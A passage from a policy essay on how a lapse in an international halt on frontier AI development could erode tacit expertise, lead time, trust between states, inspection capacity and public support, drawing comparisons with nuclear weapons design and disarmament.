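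The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had ruined, so missing skills explain only part of the delay. American designers in the 1990s had computer programs of up to a million lines, but told MacKenzie and Spinardi that design still needed human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might still make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

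Training a large AI model takes similar judgement, for instance about which data to leave out or whether a strange result in a small test will matter in a run costing millions of dollars. Barnett says that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier. If a halt lasted 20 years and they all found other work, a government that broke the halt might have to relearn a good deal, which would lengthen breakout time even if no chips had been destroyed.

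AI know-how would probably fade more slowly than bomb design, though. A copied training program can be run, but a bomb still has to be built from its drawings. Developers can also learn from a failed experiment in days, whereas bomb designers had to wait for scarce plutonium. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, as Ho recalls, and without anything like the help that Fuchs gave the Soviet bomb program.

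AI systems also now do part of the skilled work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that AI is helping them. It doesn't show that AI could replace an experienced researcher, who must also decide which experiments to run. But people restarting a programme after ten years could ask the old models for help, an option that apprentice bomb designers did not have.

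Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. In his account, states also have to dismantle the materials and institutions and undo the meaning that people attach to the weapons. MIRI's halt would leave the chips running and the public using AI every day, so it would erode much less than Ritchie thinks disarmament requires.

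In a lapse, this kind of forgetting works against the people who want to restore the rules. Companies would keep their capability researchers in practice, while the inspectors and the roughly 50 verification specialists might have nothing to inspect. Some of what these inspectors and specialists know, such as how to sense that a data centre's power log looks wrong, is as hard to write down as bomb design. Safety researchers would probably keep more of their skills, because companies need some of them to make products that work. AI systems could help newcomers read logs and write tests, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to trust an American model's finding that an American data centre was following the rules.

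### Lead time, trust and public support

A lapse also uses up time. If governments begin a pause when dangerous systems are six years away, a two-year lapse leaves four years to make them safe, or fewer if compute has accumulated. Nobody can recover those two years, although a restored pause could extend the remaining four.

Countries can also lose their lead over one another, but leads in AI are short and they may regain it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten were all within about 0.2 units, or roughly four months of progress. Even a short lapse could therefore change which country is ahead. The old terms might then be impossible to restore, because a country that had just overtaken its rival would be very unlikely to accept a share of compute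 based on its former position.

Barnett is more hopeful about trust. He rates a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and notes that Washington and Moscow agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other. How the lapse began probably matters. A government that discovered a covert project would want far more inspections than before, but if the agreement was simply allowed to expire, there would be no violation to forgive. A war between the United States and China would be much worse. Barnett thinks it could rule out even basic diplomacy and would push both sides to build more powerful AI.

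Political support could rise or fall. The longer a lapse lasts, the more people and businesses rely on the newest systems, and the more money investors have put into better ones. Barnett rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, which seems too hopeful, because he says it makes the dependence worse. He also expects companies to use their systems to persuade the public, and cites one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

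But job losses or a serious misuse of AI could quickly turn voters against the companies. Governments could make it easier for voters to support restoring the rules by promising that people could keep the AI systems they already use. That promise gets riskier the longer the lapse lasts, because those systems may come to include some that the old agreement would have banned.
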